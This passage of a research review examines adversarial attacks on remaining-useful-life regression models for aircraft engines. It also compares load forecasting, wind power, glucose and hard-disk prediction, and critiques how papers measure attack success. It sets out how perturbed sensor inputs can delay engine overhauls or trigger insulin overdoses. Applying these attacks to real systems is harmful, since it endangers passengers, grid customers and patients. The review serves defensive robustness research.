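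A threshold also gives the regression model something like a classifier's decision boundary. The attacker only needs to raise the prediction just above the threshold to prevent an overhaul. In the earlier linear example with 560 inputs, going from 38 to just over 45 takes an ε of about 0.013. Raising the prediction further does no more damage and may make the attack easier to notice.

The outcome is different if the airline updates the prediction after every cycle and overhauls an engine as soon as the prediction falls to 30 cycles. A constant upward shift of 20 cycles then delays each overhaul until 10 cycles remain, which wastes less of the engine's life but leaves a smaller safety margin. With a shift of 30 or more, the engine fails before it is overhauled. The NASA score does not reflect this change, since it rises smoothly from 17.2 for an error of +29 to 21.2 for +31.

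### Attackers with different aims

An attacker may not want the error that harms the operator most. A saboteur who wants an engine to fail in flight has to push its predicted RUL up. A competitor who wants an airline to cancel flights might push it down, and so might a repair company that earns money from every overhaul. Someone selling a used engine would want the buyer's model to overestimate its RUL, but has no interest in whether the engine fails afterwards. The seller's gain may depend on whether the prediction crosses a price threshold rather than a maintenance threshold.

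These attackers also face different risks of discovery. A workshop that takes apart an engine after a large underestimate may find little wear and start to doubt the model. After an overestimate, the first clear evidence of the error may be an engine failure.

In other fields, underestimates can be more dangerous than overestimates. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, studied forecasts of electricity demand, which grid operators use a day ahead to decide which power stations to run. If the forecast is too high, the operator starts more generators than necessary and wastes money. If it is too low, there may not be enough capacity the next day, and the operator has to cut off some customers (load shedding).

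As in the upward and downward attacks on RUL, the attacker tries to raise or lower the model's forecast itself. In the black-box tests, the attacker could change only the temperature forecasts, which operators often get from an outside service. The attacker computed the changes either on a substitute model trained on the same data or from a gradient estimated by querying the target model.

Chen and colleagues tested three types of neural network on Swiss data in which demand ranged from about 6,500 to 9,500 megawatts. Changing the temperatures by at most 4 degrees Fahrenheit raised the average forecast error from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%. They then fed the false forecasts into a simplified power system with seven generators and a reserve of 3% of forecast demand.

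Upward attacks added little cost when the temperature changes were small, but larger changes added four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000 on some days. Over ten weeks of downward attacks that changed temperatures by at most 4 degrees, load shedding occurred on 27% of days with the substitute model and 31% with the estimated gradient. On 86 to 90% of days, the scheduled generators couldn't change their output quickly enough to follow demand. Chen and colleagues don't give rates for unaltered forecasts alongside these figures, so it isn't clear how many of these days were due to the attack.

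They judge the downward attack more harmful, because the upward attack only adds the cost of running spare generators. As with the maintenance threshold, the harm depends on the available margin. On an 8,000-megawatt day, the reserve is about 240 megawatts, and even a 1-degree attack moved some hourly forecasts by more than 500 megawatts. But generators come in large units, so the actual spare capacity varies from hour to hour. In one example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500-megawatt generator off, and midday demand then exceeded the running capacity.

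A follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), added transmission-line limits, using two standard test networks with 14 and 118 connection points. Changes of a few degrees could again either raise costs or cause load shedding, depending on the attacker's aim. For wind power, Heinrich and colleagues also distinguish attackers who want to profit on the energy market from those who want to destabilise the grid. Overestimating wind power would presumably be the dangerous error, since a grid operator who expects too much wind will schedule too little other generation.

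Upward attacks are also the main concern in predicting blood glucose for people with diabetes. In the system described in *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025), a neural network predicts a patient's future glucose level, and an app uses the prediction to recommend an insulin dose. The attacker tries to make the network predict high glucose when the patient's level is normal or low, so that the app recommends too much insulin. According to *GlucOS* (2024), which presents a secure system for automated insulin delivery, an insulin overdose can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure or death within hours, and insulin can't be removed from the body once the pump has delivered it. A falsely low prediction would lead to too little insulin, which a later dose can at least partly make up for.

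These attacks also aim at thresholds. In *Learning from the Good Ones* and in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024), the attacker replaces low or normal glucose readings with values the system treats as too high, which are those above 125 milligrams per decilitre for a fasting patient or above 180 after a meal. Changing a reading from 80 to 180 is a large perturbation, so the experiments are better evidence of what false readings could do to a patient than of a weakness in the network.

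*ROAST* (2026) assumes a more careful attacker, who keeps each altered vital sign within a physiologically possible range and may preserve relationships such as the one between heart rate and blood pressure. *GlucOS* considers an attacker who serves the patient a meal with a calculated amount of carbohydrate, without touching the devices. The sensor's readings are then genuine but lead the model to the wrong dose. In the system from *Learning from the Good Ones*, the patient has to approve each dose before the pump delivers it, so the false recommendation must also look plausible to the patient for the attack to work.

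## How should success be measured when every prediction is already slightly wrong?

A remaining-useful-life (RUL) model makes errors even without an attack, so researchers have to separate those errors from the attack's effect. They also have to decide which errors matter, and the measure they choose can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

### Five engines and three attacks

Suppose a workshop inspects its engines every 30 cycles and overhauls any engine with a predicted RUL of 30 cycles or less. An attacker can move each prediction by exactly 10 cycles. The upward attack adds 10 to every prediction and the downward attack subtracts 10. The error-maximising attack moves each prediction further in the direction it is already wrong.

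| Engine | True RUL | Clean prediction | Upward | Downward | Error-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 93 | 103 | 83 | 103 |
| B | 60 | 58 | 68 | 48 | 48 |
| C | 35 | 39 | 49 | 29 | 49 |
| D | 28 | 24 | 34 | 14 | 14 |
| E | 12 | 11 | 21 | 1 | 1 |

The usual measures describe these predictions as follows:

| Measure | No attack | Upward | Downward | Error-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
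| RMSE (cycles) | 3.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.9 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 8% | 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Mean signed error (cycles) | 0 | +10 | −10 | −2 |
| Share more than 10% too high | 20% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| NASA score | 1.4 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Overhaul decisions changed | – | D missed | C too early | None |

The upward and downward attacks have the same RMSE but opposite consequences. The upward attack prevents the overhaul of engine D, which then fails two cycles before the next inspection. The downward attack sends engine C to the workshop one inspection too early, which wastes 30 cycles. If a failure costs 1,000 units and each cycle of life left at overhaul costs 1, as in the earlier example, the upward attack costs 972 units and the downward attack 30. The error-maximising attack has the worst RMSE, percentage error and NASA score, but it doesn't change any overhauls.

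### What each measure leaves out

RMSE gives the size of the errors but not their direction, yet many studies report only the size. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) measures its attacks by mean absolute error. It leaves for future work those attacks that steer a forecast towards a chosen value.

Averaging over all predictions can also understate the effect of an attack that alters only some of them. If an attack raises the error from 3 to 30 on a tenth of the time steps, the overall RMSE is only 9.9. *INTARG* (2026), which attacks forecasts of electricity use at selected moments, therefore computes RMSE only over the time steps it altered. A fair comparison also needs the clean error on those steps, because the attacker may have picked moments when the model was already inaccurate.

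Percentage errors depend heavily on engines close to failure. Engine E, with 12 cycles left, accounts for nearly half of the total percentage error under both the upward and the downward attack. The downward attack also produces the larger percentage error, although only the upward attack causes a failure.

The mean signed error shows direction, but opposite shifts cancel. Under the error-maximising attack it is only −2 cycles, even though every prediction moved by 10. Hakyemez and Gökhan report the directional imbalance, which is the absolute difference between the percentages of overestimates and underestimates. It is 100 points for both the upward and the downward attack, because the absolute value removes the direction. Their paper also shows why authors should state their sign convention. They describe underestimates as "late" and say these receive the steeper penalty, but their formula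 penalises overestimates more.

When attacks are measured by success rate, the choice of error threshold can change which model looks weaker. Roy and colleagues attacked their heat-exchanger models by altering one input. At a 20% error threshold, the attacks succeeded slightly less often on S-DeepONet than on MIMONet (51.9% against 55.8%), but at 30% they succeeded almost twice as often (17.1% against 9.4%).

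*SoK* (2024), a framework for studying adversarial examples, points out that a raw success rate makes attacks look more effective on models that already perform badly, and uses the rate on unaltered inputs as a baseline. That baseline is 20% in the five-engine example and was 28% for the LSTM that Basak and colleagues attacked. If researchers instead define success as a minimum change from the clean prediction, as in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, the baseline is zero by definition.

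The NASA score is a sum over engines, so it grows with the size of the test set. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) uses the average per engine instead. *Causal Inference based Transfer Learning with LLMs* (2025), also on RUL prediction, treats scores as comparable only on the same test set. This stricter rule is safer because a few large errors can still dominate an average.

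Those large errors may not be the dangerous ones. Adeel (2026), in *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS*, tested rescaling the sensors separately for each operating condition. On FD002, this lowered the RMSE of a decision-tree model from 29.2 to 28.2 cycles but raised its NASA score from 12,616 to 13,289. The mean signed error hardly changed, from −9.95 to −9.60. Underestimates contributed 12,602 points of the new score and overestimates only 687, so early predictions made up about 95% of the score, even though it is designed to penalise late ones more heavily. When Adeel resampled the test engines, the 95% interval for the change in the score was −2,119 to +3,706.

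Much of this probably comes from the cap on predictions. Adeel's model could not predict more than 125 cycles, but 57 of the 259 test engines had more than that left. An engine with a true RUL of 190 and a prediction of 125 adds 147 points to the score. Lowering that prediction by 20 cycles adds another 543, as much as raising 85 perfect predictions by 20 cycles each. On such a test set, an attacker can make the model's score very bad by slightly lowering the predictions for healthy engines.

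Counting changed decisions is closer to what an operator cares about, but the count needs splitting by direction. In the example, the upward and downward attacks each change one decision in five. Assigning costs solves this problem. Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023), in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, define

$$M = \frac{R - R_{\text{perfect}}}{R_{\text{perfect}}},$$

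where R is the average maintenance cost per engine divided by the average number of cycles until replacement or failure. R_perfect is the same ratio for a planner who knows exactly when each engine will fail. They did not study attacks, but M could be computed with and without one. The calculation needs complete engine lives, so they used 20 of the FD001 training engines, whose records run to failure.

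M depends on the maintenance rule and the assumed costs as well as on the predictions. When a failure cost ten times as much as a planned replacement, M for one LSTM design was 1.6% under one rule and 4.8% under another, which replaced 13 of the 20 engines 10 cycles earlier. Rare failures can also dominate M, as large errors dominate the NASA score. In a test where a failure cost 100 times as much as a planned replacement, a slightly more relaxed rule let two of 80 engines fail. Those two failures would raise the average cost per engine to about 3.5 times that of a planned replacement.

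### Change from the clean prediction and error against the truth

The change from the clean prediction shows how far an attacker can shift the model's output within the budget, and an operator can measure it on engines still in service. The error against the truth shows how wrong the prediction the operator receives is. An upward attack on an underestimate can produce a large change and still reduce the error.

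For a whole fleet, let d be the signed error of each clean prediction and s the shift caused by the attack. With a bar for the average over all engines, the mean squared error under attack is

$$\overline{d^2} + \overline{s^2} + 2\,\overline{ds}.$$

In the five-engine example, the first two terms are 9.2 and 100 for all three attacks. The third term is 0 for the upward and downward attacks and 56 for the error-maximising attack, which adds to the existing errors.

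Readers can't separate these terms if a paper reports only the error under attack, because a high figure could come from a sensitive model or from one that was already inaccurate. If the paper also gives the clean error and the size of the shift, readers can work out the last term. Reporting only the shift makes it harder to compare models. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* measures attacks from the clean forecast and acknowledges that the resulting robustness scores are not directly comparable between models with different baseline errors.

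### The wind-power experiments

Heinrich and colleagues proposed a single score for targeted and semi-targeted attacks that combines the damage to accuracy with how close the forecast comes to the attacker's goal. They tested it on two kinds of wind-power model:

- **Single wind farms.** Ten LSTMs, one for each of ten Australian wind farms, predicted power for each of the next eight hours. Their inputs were the past 12 hours of measured power and the wind-speed forecasts for the eight hours ahead.
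- **All of Germany.** A convolutional network predicted the country's onshore wind power from weather maps of 100 × 85 cells. It used five hourly maps, or 42,500 wind speeds, for each hour it predicted. Heinrich and colleagues trained eight versions on different periods between 2019 and 2021.

The attacker could change only the wind speeds, by up to 0.15 standard deviations (about 0.5 metres per second). All the gradient attacks started from the clean input and ran 100 steps of PGD. The untargeted attack maximised the error, and the semi-targeted attacks aimed for one of four equal bands of installed capacity. The targeted attacks aimed for a rising, falling, constant or zigzag pattern over the eight hours. As a baseline, the researchers drew random noise 100 times and kept the most damaging draw.

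The performance robustness score (PRS) measures the damage to accuracy:

$$\text{PRS} = \min\left(1,\; \exp\left(1 - \frac{\text{RMSE under attack}}{\text{clean RMSE}}\right)\right).$$

It is 1 if the attack does not increase the error, 0.37 if the error doubles and 0.14 if it triples. The deformation robustness score (DRS) measures the attacker's progress:

$$\text{DRS} = \min\left(1,\; \exp\left(1 - \frac{\text{clean distance to the goal}}{\text{distance to the goal under attack}}\right)\right).$$

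For a targeted attack, the distance is the RMSE between the forecast and the attacker's pattern. For a semi-targeted attack, it is the root mean square amount by which the forecast lies outside the band. The DRS falls to 0.37 when the attack halves the distance.

The Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{TARS} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{PRS} \cdot \text{DRS}}{\text{PRS} + \text{DRS}}.$$

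Heinrich and colleagues argue that a targeted attack can miss its target and still ruin the forecast, so a model is robust only if both subscores are high. The harmonic mean reflects this by giving 0.18 for subscores of 0.9 and 0.1, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5. A more general version lets users give one subscore more weight.

They also repeated the tests after adversarial training, in which every training example was an attacked one. They used untargeted PGD for this and recomputed the perturbations at each training step. RMSE is in percent of installed capacity:

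| | LSTM, ordinary training | LSTM, adversarial training | Convolutional, ordinary training | Convolutional, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, no attack | 12.9 | 13.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| RMSE, random noise | 13.0 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| RMSE, untargeted attack | 15.3 | 15.0 | 46.2 | 7.8 |
| TARS, four bands | 0.78–0.84 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.46–0.67 |
| TARS, four patterns | 0.86–0.90 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.69–0.79 |

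Under the untargeted attack, the ordinarily trained convolutional network's error rose by 41 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the LSTMs. The 41-point rise is far more than a real change in the wind as small as the attacker's could explain. In one LSTM example, the forecast didn't closely follow the attacker's pattern until the attacker was allowed to make changes 20 times as large. The altered wind speeds then often had a similar shape to the forecast, which suggests that the LSTM was responding sensibly to false wind data.

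Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the gap, since small changes to thousands of wind speeds can add up. This is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the cause because the two kinds of model also differ in architecture, region and forecasting task.

Adversarial training made the convolutional network much more robust, even against targeted attacks not used in training. Before it, at least three quarters of the test forecasts had a TARS of almost zero for every pattern. Afterwards, at least three quarters scored above 0.55, though attacks on some individual forecasts still succeeded. The training also raised the network's error on clean data by about a fifth. The LSTMs had less room to improve, and their error under the untargeted attack fell by only 0.3 points.

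### What the combined score assumes

Both parts of the TARS are ratios, and dividing by the clean error puts accurate models at a disadvantage. If an attack raises one model's RMSE from 2 to 6 cycles and another's from 10 to 14, the PRS is 0.14 for the first and 0.67 for the second. Both errors grew by 4 cycles, and the first model is still more accurate under attack than the second is without one. The ratio also favours the LSTMs in the wind-power comparison, since their clean error was about 2.5 times that of the convolutional network. But the error increases of 2.4 and 41 points are so far apart that ranking the models by absolute increase would give the same order.

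Heinrich and colleagues compute the scores for each forecast before averaging them. Because the PRS can't exceed 1, forecasts that improve can't offset those that get worse in the average PRS. Under random noise, the convolutional network's average PRS was 0.93, even though its RMSE fell slightly, from 5.24% to 5.22%.

Scoring each prediction separately gives odd results for an RUL model, which outputs one number. In the five-engine example, engine D has the highest PRS under the upward attack, 0.61, because its error grows only from 4 cycles below the truth to 6 above. Yet engine D is the one that fails. Under the downward attack, the best score goes to engine C, which is sent to the workshop too early.

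The DRS depends on how far away the attacker places the target. Suppose an attack raises a prediction from 60 to 70 cycles. If the target is 80, the attack has halved the distance to it and the DRS is 0.37. If the target is 160, the same shift gives a DRS of 0.89, and the model looks robust.

If the clean forecast is already inside the attacker's band, the formula gives a DRS of 1, as if the attack had failed. This probably explains why the ordinarily trained convolutional network had a DRS of 0.59 for the lowest band but at most 0.18 for the others, since a country's wind turbines often produce less than a quarter of their capacity. Excluding forecasts that already meet the attacker's goal would avoid this problem.

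The TARS reflects the direction of an attack only through the choice of target. Heinrich and colleagues recommend analysing what an attacker might want, then computing the score separately for every relevant target. For RUL, this means at least one score for attempts to raise the prediction and one for attempts to lower it.

Other researchers have since adapted the score. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) replaces RMSE with a measure of classification accuracy and applies the DRS to the network's internal representation of a sound. In its strongest targeted attack on an ordinarily trained network, the PRS was 0.07, the DRS 0.71 and the TARS 0.12. A reader can tell from the TARS that there is a problem, but needs the PRS and DRS to see that accuracy collapsed while the attacker remained far from the target.

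*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* uses a different measure, the relative error deviation (RED). For untargeted attacks, RED is the increase in error divided by the clean error. For targeted attacks, it is the share of the distance to the target that the attack removes. Unlike the PRS, RED can distinguish between very severe attacks. On solar-power data, a gradient attack gave the forecasting model TimesFM an average RED of 48.8, so the error grew to about 50 times its clean value. The PRS would round to 0.00 for both that increase and a sevenfold one.

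Because the RED still divides by the clean error, it can exaggerate an attack on a very accurate model, according to the same study. The study therefore also includes robustness curves, which show the absolute error at each perturbation budget. For an RUL model, separate curves of the average signed shift under upward and downward attacks would also show whether the model is easier to push up or down.

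## How far have attacks moved remaining-useful-life predictions in experiments?

In published experiments, the strongest gradient attacks have added roughly 30 to 60 cycles to the average error of RUL models, and more than 100 cycles on one network. Almost all the experiments date from 2020 to 2024, and most use small networks and the simulated engines of FD001. The papers often report only the size of the errors, and some of their figures contradict each other, so these numbers need checking.

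### Three objectives on the same network

In *Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning*, Zhou, Canady and colleagues (2020) ran error-maximising, upward and downward attacks on the same LSTM. They noted that researchers seldom discuss upward and downward attacks, although these matter for maintenance.

Their LSTM received 50 cycles of 24 values, made up of all 21 sensors and the three operating settings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker knew the whole model and could change the sensor readings but not the settings, which left 1,050 of the 1,200 inputs open to attack. Each attack took 50 PGD steps. The table gives the mean absolute error in cycles:

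| Budget ε | Error-maximising | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| 0.02 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| 0.04 | 59.6 | 59.4 | 46.2 |
| 0.06 | 68.4 | 66.9 | 52.2 |
| 0.08 | 70.7 | 71.4 | 55.9 |
| 0.10 | 73.1 | 75.3 | 58.2 |

With the smallest budget in the table, 2% of each sensor's range, the upward attack adds 32.5 cycles to the average error, more than half of the 61.9 it adds with a budget five times as large. In a linear model, five times the budget would produce five times the shift, so this LSTM is far from linear over the range of budgets tested.

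Part of the effect may come from sensors whose readings never vary and so carry no information. Zhou and colleagues kept the seven sensors that Hossain and colleagues drop, and let the attacker alter them. A network learns little in training about how to respond to changes in these sensors, so they may be unusually easy to exploit. A real operator could also spot the changes easily, because any variation in these readings would be abnormal.

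Zhou and colleagues observed that the attacks raised predictions more readily than they lowered them. The errors in the table seem consistent with this but are weak evidence for it. If a model already overestimates on average, an upward attack adds to the existing errors and a downward attack partly cancels them, even when both move the predictions equally far. Equal shifts could therefore produce average errors that differ by up to twice the clean error, or 26.8 cycles here, which is more than the largest gap in the table, 17.1 cycles.

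The evidence that upward attacks work better is much stronger for another version of the LSTM, trained with random noise added to the data. Its clean error was 16.6 cycles, so existing errors could explain a gap of at most 33.2 cycles between the two attacks. With a budget of 0.10, the upward attack raised the error to 127.9 cycles and the downward attack to 60.2. That gap of 67.7 cycles is more than existing errors could explain, so this network was easier to push up. One likely reason is that predictions near failure have little room to fall before they reach zero. Predictions evidently had no matching upper limit, since an average error of 128 cycles means that many went well past the usual training cap of 125.

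On the same network, with a budget of 0.10, the error-maximising attack reached an average error of 100.6 cycles, 27 fewer than the upward attack. A perfect search for the largest error would produce at least as much error as the upward attack on every engine, so the error-maximising attack missed larger errors on some engines. If all engines responded alike, pushing about 60% of predictions up and 40% down would give this average.

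This is probably the wrong-direction trap described earlier, in which gradient steps lead towards the smaller of two possible errors. Zhou and colleagues describe the reference value as the true RUL in one place and the clean prediction in another, but the trap can occur with either. Running both directional attacks and keeping the larger error for each engine would have given an average error of at least 127.9 cycles.

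Zhou and colleagues also trained classifiers on the same engines. One sorted engines into "critical", "degrading" and "steady". Its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 58.1% with a budget of 0.02, then hardly changed as the budget rose to 0.10, while the regression errors kept growing. Another classified engines only by whether they had 15 cycles or fewer left, and its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 2.2% with a budget of 0.10. The researchers suspect that class balance and label encoding explain the difference between the two classifiers.

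### Four attacks on 37 engines

Mode and Hoque's experiments, also from 2020, covered FGSM and BIM. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues, a group that includes Mode and Hoque, added PGD, PGD with restarts and a bidirectional LSTM (Bi-LSTM), which reads each window both forwards and backwards. Both papers test 37 FD001 engines with at least 150 recorded cycles and use a budget of 0.3. These are the RMSEs in cycles:

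| Network | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD | PGD with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.92 | 18.35 | 31.23 | 40.94 | 45.38 |
| LSTM | 5.83 | 13.65 | 26.35 | 37.07 | 42.38 |
| GRU | 5.77 | 11.22 | 25.79 | 36.14 | 40.56 |
| Bi-LSTM | 5.81 | 12.77 | 26.23 | 36.97 | 41.03 |

BIM does about twice as much damage as FGSM. Kundu and colleagues attribute such differences to the small changes that iterative methods add at each step, but small steps help only if the gradient changes along the way. A budget of 0.3 must therefore be well outside the range where a single gradient is reliable.

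PGD's random start adds roughly another 10 cycles, which suggests that the loss has several separate peaks within the budget. Some starts may also have avoided the wrong-direction trap, which is easier here than in the earlier linear example because the clean errors are small and the budget is large.

Mode and Hoque write that FGSM "increases" the CNN's RMSE by 231%, but the RMSE rises from 7.92 to 18.35, an increase of 132%. Their other RMSE percentages contain the same mistake, so BIM's "394%" on the CNN should be 294%. Kundu and colleagues correctly give the same results as multiples of the clean RMSE. In their abstract, they report an effect of "up to 11X", but the largest multiple at this budget is 7.3. They also say their PGD attacks produce up to four times the RMSE of FGSM and BIM, but the largest ratios in the table are 3.6 against FGSM and 1.6 against BIM.

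The choice of engines also makes the multiples larger. The GRU's clean RMSE was 7.62 cycles on the test set used to compare the networks, but 5.77 on the 37 engines with long records. If PGD with restarts had added the same 34.8 cycles to the higher figure, the RMSE would have grown to 5.6 times its clean value instead of 7.0. Ranking networks by these multiples can also be misleading. The CNN has the largest error both before and after this attack, but its multiple is the smallest, 5.7, which makes it look the most robust.

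Between these two papers, Gungor and colleagues tested white-box attacks on several RUL models and proposed a stacking ensemble, in which one model learns to combine the predictions of others. Kundu and colleagues criticise that work for not testing transfer or a range of budgets. They report that their PGD attacks cause up to three times the RMSE of the attacks Gungor and colleagues used. One of those earlier attacks was the momentum iterative method, a version of BIM that carries over part of its previous direction. The comparison shows which attacks are stronger only if the networks, engines and budgets are the same.

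### The same attack in opposite directions

Both papers describe what happened to two engines when the attacks targeted the CNN:

| | Engine 33 | Engine 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction | 125 | 132 |
| FGSM | 176 | 97 |
| BIM | 250 | 78 |
| PGD | 234 | 70 |
| PGD with restarts | 239 | 75 |

BIM doubled the prediction for engine 33 and cut the one for engine 4 by 41%. If the attack measured error from the true RUL, as its formula seems to indicate, the network had probably already overestimated engine 33's RUL and underestimated engine 4's. As in the 2020 paper, the attacker's stated goal is to cause early or delayed maintenance, but the attacker can't choose which. Neither paper reports how many of the 37 predictions rose and how many fell, so we can't tell from the RMSEs whether the attacks would mainly have caused missed overhauls or unnecessary ones.

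In the 2020 paper, Mode and Hoque describe engine 33's changes from 125 to 176 and from 125 to 250 as rises of 14% and 20%, but they are rises of 41% and 100%. The printed figures may be garbled versions of 1.4 and 2.0 times. They also call the engine number 33 in one sentence and number 9 in another. Their percentages for engine 4 are correct, but the 2023 paper wrongly gives the fall from 132 to 97 as a 1.26-fold decrease instead of 1.36-fold.

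The results for PGD with restarts are also odd. On engine 4, 30 restarts did less damage to the prediction than a single run, and on engine 33 both versions did less than BIM. This would be unlikely if the attack kept the most damaging restart for each engine. The code may instead have kept the restart with the highest loss over the whole test set, which would understate how much an attacker could distort the prediction for a particular engine.

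A prediction of 250 remaining cycles might not fool anyone. Engine 33 already had at least 150 cycles on record, so the attacked prediction implies a total life of at least 400 cycles, while the longest-lived training engine in FD001 failed after 362. An attack that raised the prediction only up to a set limit could have delayed maintenance with a much more believable number.

Both papers also track engine 17 over time. The CNN's attacked predictions followed the same downward trend as the clean ones but stayed far from them. The GRU's attacked predictions stayed almost constant until cycle 104 under FGSM, 129 under BIM, 140 under PGD and 145 under PGD with restarts, and then began to fall. Kundu and colleagues call this deceptive, because an engineer would think the engine was healthy and needed no maintenance.

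FGSM may have held the GRU's prediction steady for only about 24 cycles, because the GRU needs 80 cycles of data to fill its window. This assumes the count starts at the beginning of the engine's record. When training labels are capped, a flat prediction is also normal early in an engine's life and becomes suspicious only later. The CNN's predictions were shifted but still fell, so the attack on it might be harder to detect.

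### Transfer between networks

Kundu and colleagues also computed altered inputs on one network and applied them to the others. The next table gives the RMSEs for PGD with restarts. Entries where the two networks are the same repeat the white-box results above.

| Computed on | Applied to CNN | Applied to LSTM | Applied to GRU | Applied to Bi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 45.38 | 40.45 | 40.11 | 35.43 |
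| LSTM | 44.75 | 42.38 | 30.63 | 39.87 |
| GRU | 43.83 | 29.52 | 40.56 | 25.96 |
| Bi-LSTM | 45.66 | 32.65 | 28.35 | 41.03 |

Even the weakest transferred attack, computed on the GRU and applied to the Bi-LSTM, raised the RMSE to more than four times its clean value. Inputs computed on any of the models easily misled the CNN, and those computed on the Bi-LSTM increased its error slightly more than those computed on the CNN itself. Inputs computed on the CNN transferred best to the LSTM and the GRU, but those computed on the LSTM worked better on the Bi-LSTM.

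These numbers don't show whether the direction of the shift also transfers. When the attacker maximises the error on a substitute network, the substitute's own error usually determines whether the attack pushes predictions up or down. If the substitute overestimates an engine's remaining life and the target underestimates it, the transferred attack first makes the target more accurate, and causes harm only if it pushes the prediction well past the true value. If the attacker instead aimed to raise the substitute's prediction, the direction would not depend on the substitute's error.

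Some of the transfer figures are doubtful. The 2020 and 2023 papers both give FGSM and BIM results for transfers among the CNN, LSTM and GRU. For the transfers from the LSTM and the GRU, the results agree to two decimal places. For the transfers from the CNN, all four differ, and by whole numbers:

| Transfer | 2020 paper | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| CNN to LSTM, FGSM | 17.76 | 18.76 |
| CNN to LSTM, BIM | 28.45 | 29.45 |
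| CNN to GRU, FGSM | 12.23 | 14.23 |
| CNN to GRU, BIM | 24.12 | 27.12 |

Rerunning the experiment would be unlikely to change four results by exactly 1, 1, 2 and 3 cycles, so one of the papers probably contains copying errors. The general finding that attacks transfer doesn't depend on these four entries, but the claim that the CNN's altered inputs transfer best partly depends on them.

### How small is a budget of 0.3?

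Like Mode and Hoque, Kundu and colleagues call the attacks stealthy at this budget, and they say the altered readings look very similar to the originals. Both papers describe the scale only as "normalized", but the readings in their plots lie roughly between 0 and 0.8, and Basak and colleagues scaled the data from 0 to 1 when they attacked the same LSTM and GRU. On that scale, FGSM moves readings by 30% of the sensor's range, and the difference between neighbouring readings can change by 60% of the range if the gradient changes sign between them. A curve altered this much seems unlikely to closely resemble the original.

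The papers also test larger budgets on the GRU. Kundu and colleagues measured an RMSE of 82.89 cycles using PGD with restarts at a budget of 1.3. However, on a scale from 0 to 1, this budget lets a reading move by more than its whole range. Mode and Hoque took their upper limit of 1.4 from a paper on time-series classification, whose data may have had a different scale.

The damage also looks small for a budget of 0.3. PGD with restarts raised the RMSE of Kundu and colleagues' LSTM to 42.38. Zhou and colleagues used one fifteenth of that budget, 0.02, and raised their LSTM's mean absolute error to 47.1 cycles. Their LSTM's RMSE must have been at least as high, because RMSE is never smaller than the mean absolute error of the same predictions. Basak and colleagues' fixed pattern, with a budget of 0.01, more than tripled the percentage error of Mode and Hoque's LSTM. These studies used different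 engines, windows and error measures, but the gap is wide enough to need an explanation.

The experiments may not have applied the 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or the attacks may have made poor use of the change they were allowed. The transfer results support the second explanation. FGSM computed on the LSTM raised that network's RMSE to 13.65, while FGSM computed on the CNN raised it to 17.76 or 18.76, depending on the paper. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the white-box figures are best read as lower limits on what a change of 0.3 could do. They don't show that a change small enough to escape notice would raise the error as much.

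Zhou and colleagues say that researchers often assume an attack is stealthy once they have limited the size of the change. Zhou and colleagues use limits of 1 to 10%, which are easier to defend than 30%, but a small limit on each reading doesn't guarantee that the altered readings look plausible together.

### From engines to hard disks

In 2024, Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues tested attacks on data from real hard disks rather than simulated engines in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*. They used nine years of records from the storage company Backblaze and an LSTM that predicts how many days a disk has left. The inputs run from 0 to 255, and the attacker could change each by between 3 and 11, or 1.2 to 4.3% of the scale. Both attacks, FGSM and BIM, maximised the prediction error.

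| Budget ε | RMSE under FGSM (days) | Increase | RMSE under BIM (days) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.124 | 73% | 0.134 | 88% |
| 7 | 0.215 | 201% | 0.251 | 250% |
| 11 | 0.298 | 317% | 0.361 | 405% |

The percentages here are correct, but they make the damage look larger than it is. Without an attack, the RMSE was 0.0715 days (1.7 hours), and the strongest attack raised it to 8.7 hours. The predictions covered only the last five days before failure, so an extra seven hours of error would matter little for most replacement decisions.

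The clean RMSE is also an unreliable baseline, because Krishan and colleagues attacked the version of the model with the lowest test error. On the validation data, which they had also kept out of training, that version had an RMSE of 0.85 days without any attack. This is more than twice its worst RMSE under attack on the test data, so the effect of the attacks would look small by comparison.

The task may also have been too easy. Every disk in the data was in its last five days, and the model received five days of readings at a time. If each window covered the same five days before failure, the network could learn to output the same countdown every time without using the readings. The models for longer periods did much worse. The one covering the last 45 days had a test RMSE of 79.9 days, while always predicting the midpoint would give about 13 days.

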